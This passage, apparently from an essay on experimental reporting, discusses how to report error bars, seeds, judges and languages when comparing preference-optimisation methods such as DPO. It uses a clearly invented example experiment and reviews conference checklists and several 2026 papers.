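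A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, had a worse fault than rounding. It gave five copies of the same text in one batch scores between −1.98 and −2.74, with no error message. Scoring a few identical texts takes seconds and would reveal this fault. Interconnects also warns that a common data-loading tool can add or drop test examples, so a paper should report the number of examples it actually scored.

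Interconnects concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most such results. This is a fair warning about comparing papers that don't record their settings, and an error that size is as large as many gaps between methods. The conclusion is too pessimistic about repeating a result whose settings are recorded, because the same batches on the same software and hardware usually give the same scores.

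### A reporting paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented experiment that compares DPO with an imaginary method called N.

> We trained chat model M (8 billion parameters, revision 4c1e) for one pass over 60,000 preference pairs from dataset D (revision 9a07). The pairs are in English; other languages make up less than 0.5%, according to a language detector and a hand check. We trained five models with DPO (β = 0.1, training seeds 1–5) and five with N (β = 2, training seeds 6–10), after trying six settings of each method on 200 separate prompts. Each model answered the same 500 English test prompts four times at temperature 0.7, with at most 1,024 tokens (sampling seeds 11–14). Judge J, version of 14 May 2026, compared each answer with a stored answer from M, in an order set by seed 21. We counted a tie as half a win. DPO's five win rates were 51.9, 50.4, 54.1, 51.3 and 52.8%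 (mean 52.1, standard deviation 1.4). N's were 55.4, 57.6, 54.3, 56.5 and 53.7% (mean 55.5, standard deviation 1.6). N's mean was 3.4 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 6.2, p = 0.02). The standard error of 1.4 combines 1.0 from a bootstrap over whole prompts (10,000 resamples, seed 31) with 0.95 from the variation between training runs; the interval uses a t-distribution with 36 degrees of freedom. We planned this comparison in advance and made no other on the test prompts. We did not test other languages. We release the ten models, all 20,000 answers and verdicts, the judge's prompt, and a file with the remaining settings and software versions.

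A reader can check much of this without the files, by calculating the 0.95 from the ten win rates and combining it with 1.0 to get 1.4. A reader who prefers to count ties as losses can recalculate the win rates from the released verdicts.

### Three faulty versions

Suppose the paper had reported N's score only as "55.5 ± 1.2". The reader would have to guess what the 1.2 means:

| Meaning of 1.2 | 95% interval for N's win rate |
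|---|---|
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 54.3 to 56.7 |
| Standard deviation across five training runs | 54.0 to 57.0 |
| Standard error over prompts | 53.1 to 57.9 |
| Standard error across five training runs | 52.2 to 58.8 |

The widest interval is almost three times as wide as the narrowest. Adding "standard deviation across five training runs" removes the ambiguity.

It would also be wrong to write "N is a better training method than DPO: it leads by 3.4 points (95% interval over prompts, 1.4 to 5.4)". The claim is about a method, so its interval also has to account for variation between training runs. Here the full interval, 0.6 to 6.2, still excludes zero. If the same lead had come from a single run of each method, the full interval would have included zero, even though the interval over prompts would have excluded it.

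The third version, "N produces better-aligned models", doesn't specify a language or a behaviour. Someone building a Korean assistant could take it as a reason to use N, and someone worried about harmful requests could take it as evidence about refusals, but the experiment didn't measure performance in Korean or refusals. The less impressive claim, "Judge J preferred N's answers to English prompts more often than DPO's", describes what the team found.

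### What conferences ask for

Many papers on preference optimisation go to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS or to the language-technology conferences that use ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system. Both require authors to complete a checklist.

| Subject | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Authors state what varies, how they calculated the bars, and whether these are standard deviations or standard errors | Authors give error bars or other summary statistics |
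| Runs and seeds | No separate question | Authors state whether a figure is a single run, an average or the best of several seeds |
| Languages | No question | Authors name the language of all language data, even for well-known benchmarks |
| Limits of the claim | Authors discuss having few datasets or few runs | Authors discuss having few datasets, languages or runs |
| Answering "no" | Acceptable with a good reason | Acceptable with a good reason |

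Neither checklist mentions tie rules or the resampling unit, so authors can answer every question truthfully and still leave out details that another team needs. NAACL's older *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 conference, was more specific about runs. Its items included the exact number of training and evaluation runs for any result that involved several experiments.

The NeurIPS question has become stricter about definitions but less direct about seeds. The 2021 version, quoted in *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), was a single line that gave repeated runs with different random seeds as its example of error bars. Under the 2026 wording, authors can answer "yes" with an interval over prompts from one training run, provided they describe it as such.

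Recht considers the 2021 question reasonable, because the answer shows whether a result is stable, but he criticises the statistical requirements that NeurIPS added later. His criticism is fair when the differences are large. For example, SGRPO's nine-point lead over DPO in Li's mathematics experiments is clear without a bootstrap. Most published gaps between preference-optimisation methods are much smaller, and interpreting them requires the details that NeurIPS asks for in the newer wording.

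There is little good evidence on how often papers comply. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) studied authors' answers to earlier checklists, including those at EMNLP 2020, which had 3,666 submissions. These answers record what authors believe they reported, so checking compliance requires reading the papers. The 2025 review by Yong and colleagues found that safety papers poorly document the languages they use. Two preference-optimisation papers, one by Dang and colleagues and one by Krasnodębska and colleagues, compared training data in several languages without reporting the spread between training seeds, but two papers are too few to show how common this omission is.

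ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would appear with their completed checklists, starting with EMNLP 2025. Readers can then check, for example, whether a "yes" on error bars matches the results table in the same file.

### Two papers from 2026

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. They tested whether choosing pairs by the model's uncertainty works better than choosing at random, and found little benefit. In their reproducibility statement, they promise the code, data splits, judge prompts, settings and seeds, and they release the trained models. The results tables give the mean and standard deviation over seeds, mostly 42, 43 and 44.

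Publishing means and standard deviations helps readers check a paper's conclusions. Oh and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between choosing preference pairs by uncertainty and choosing them at random for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with Skywork as the judge, but they don't name a test. The average win rates on UltraFeedback prompts were 61.5% for selection by uncertainty and 42.6% for random selection. Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations also shows no significant difference, but the 95% interval extends about 50 points either side of the 19-point gap, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either method.

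Means and standard deviations can also hide what happened in individual runs. One entry for random selection is a win rate of 0.737 ± 0.387. The top of that range is above 100%, which is impossible and is the kind of error bar NeurIPS warns authors about. Three win rates can have this mean and standard deviation only if one is about 29% and the other two are above 90%. Oh and colleagues explain that some seeds collapsed, but listing the three win rates would have shown this directly.

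For their DPO experiment, Afrin and Shihab report the difference for each of the three seeds, treat the training run as the unit of replication, and state that the result shows neither a benefit nor equivalence. But they didn't record the exact versions of the models they downloaded, and write that they can't honestly reconstruct them. The training logs and individual answers are also missing. Their account of the DPO experiment omits $\beta$ and the learning rate, although both are on their own list of required information.

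Readers can therefore trust Afrin and Shihab's interval more easily than they can repeat the experiment. For Oh and colleagues' paper, repeating the experiment is easier than interpreting the claim about significance. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their results extend to tasks in other languages. Oh and colleagues' limitations cover model size, datasets and judges but not language, although both of their datasets are mainly English.

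### When several runs cost too much

Repeating a large training run can take too much compute, and NeurIPS accepts this as a reason for leaving out error bars. But sometimes a team could have repeated its runs with the compute it used for tuning. Trying 20 settings of a new method once each takes as much compute as running two methods ten times each. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review ask authors to account for the computing time of preliminary or failed experiments, which lets reviewers see whether the team could have used some of it to run more seeds. Training methods that need less compute also make repetition easier. Oh and colleagues used LoRA to repeat their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model.

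If the large run is too expensive to repeat, the team can repeat a small version of it. This can reveal a broken seed or a method that sometimes collapses, but the spread across seeds may not carry over to the large model. In one of Oh and colleagues' comparisons, with the same judge and random selection, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 38.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. A paper that uses a spread from small runs should therefore name the model it came from and leave that spread out of the large model's error bar.

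Releasing the trained model lets other researchers test it with new prompts, another judge or another language without having to train it themselves. If the paper also records the training settings, other teams can add training runs. Five teams that each train one model per method with those settings would together have five runs of each method. Their results would also include differences between laboratories, which is useful to anyone who plans to train with the method elsewhere.

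A team with a single run of each method can still make the narrower claim that its N model beats its DPO model on English prompts of the kind tested. This claim needs no further training runs and is enough for someone choosing between the two released models. Someone who wants to train N on their own data needs evidence about the method, and a single large run is a reason to try N alongside DPO, but not to replace DPO with N.
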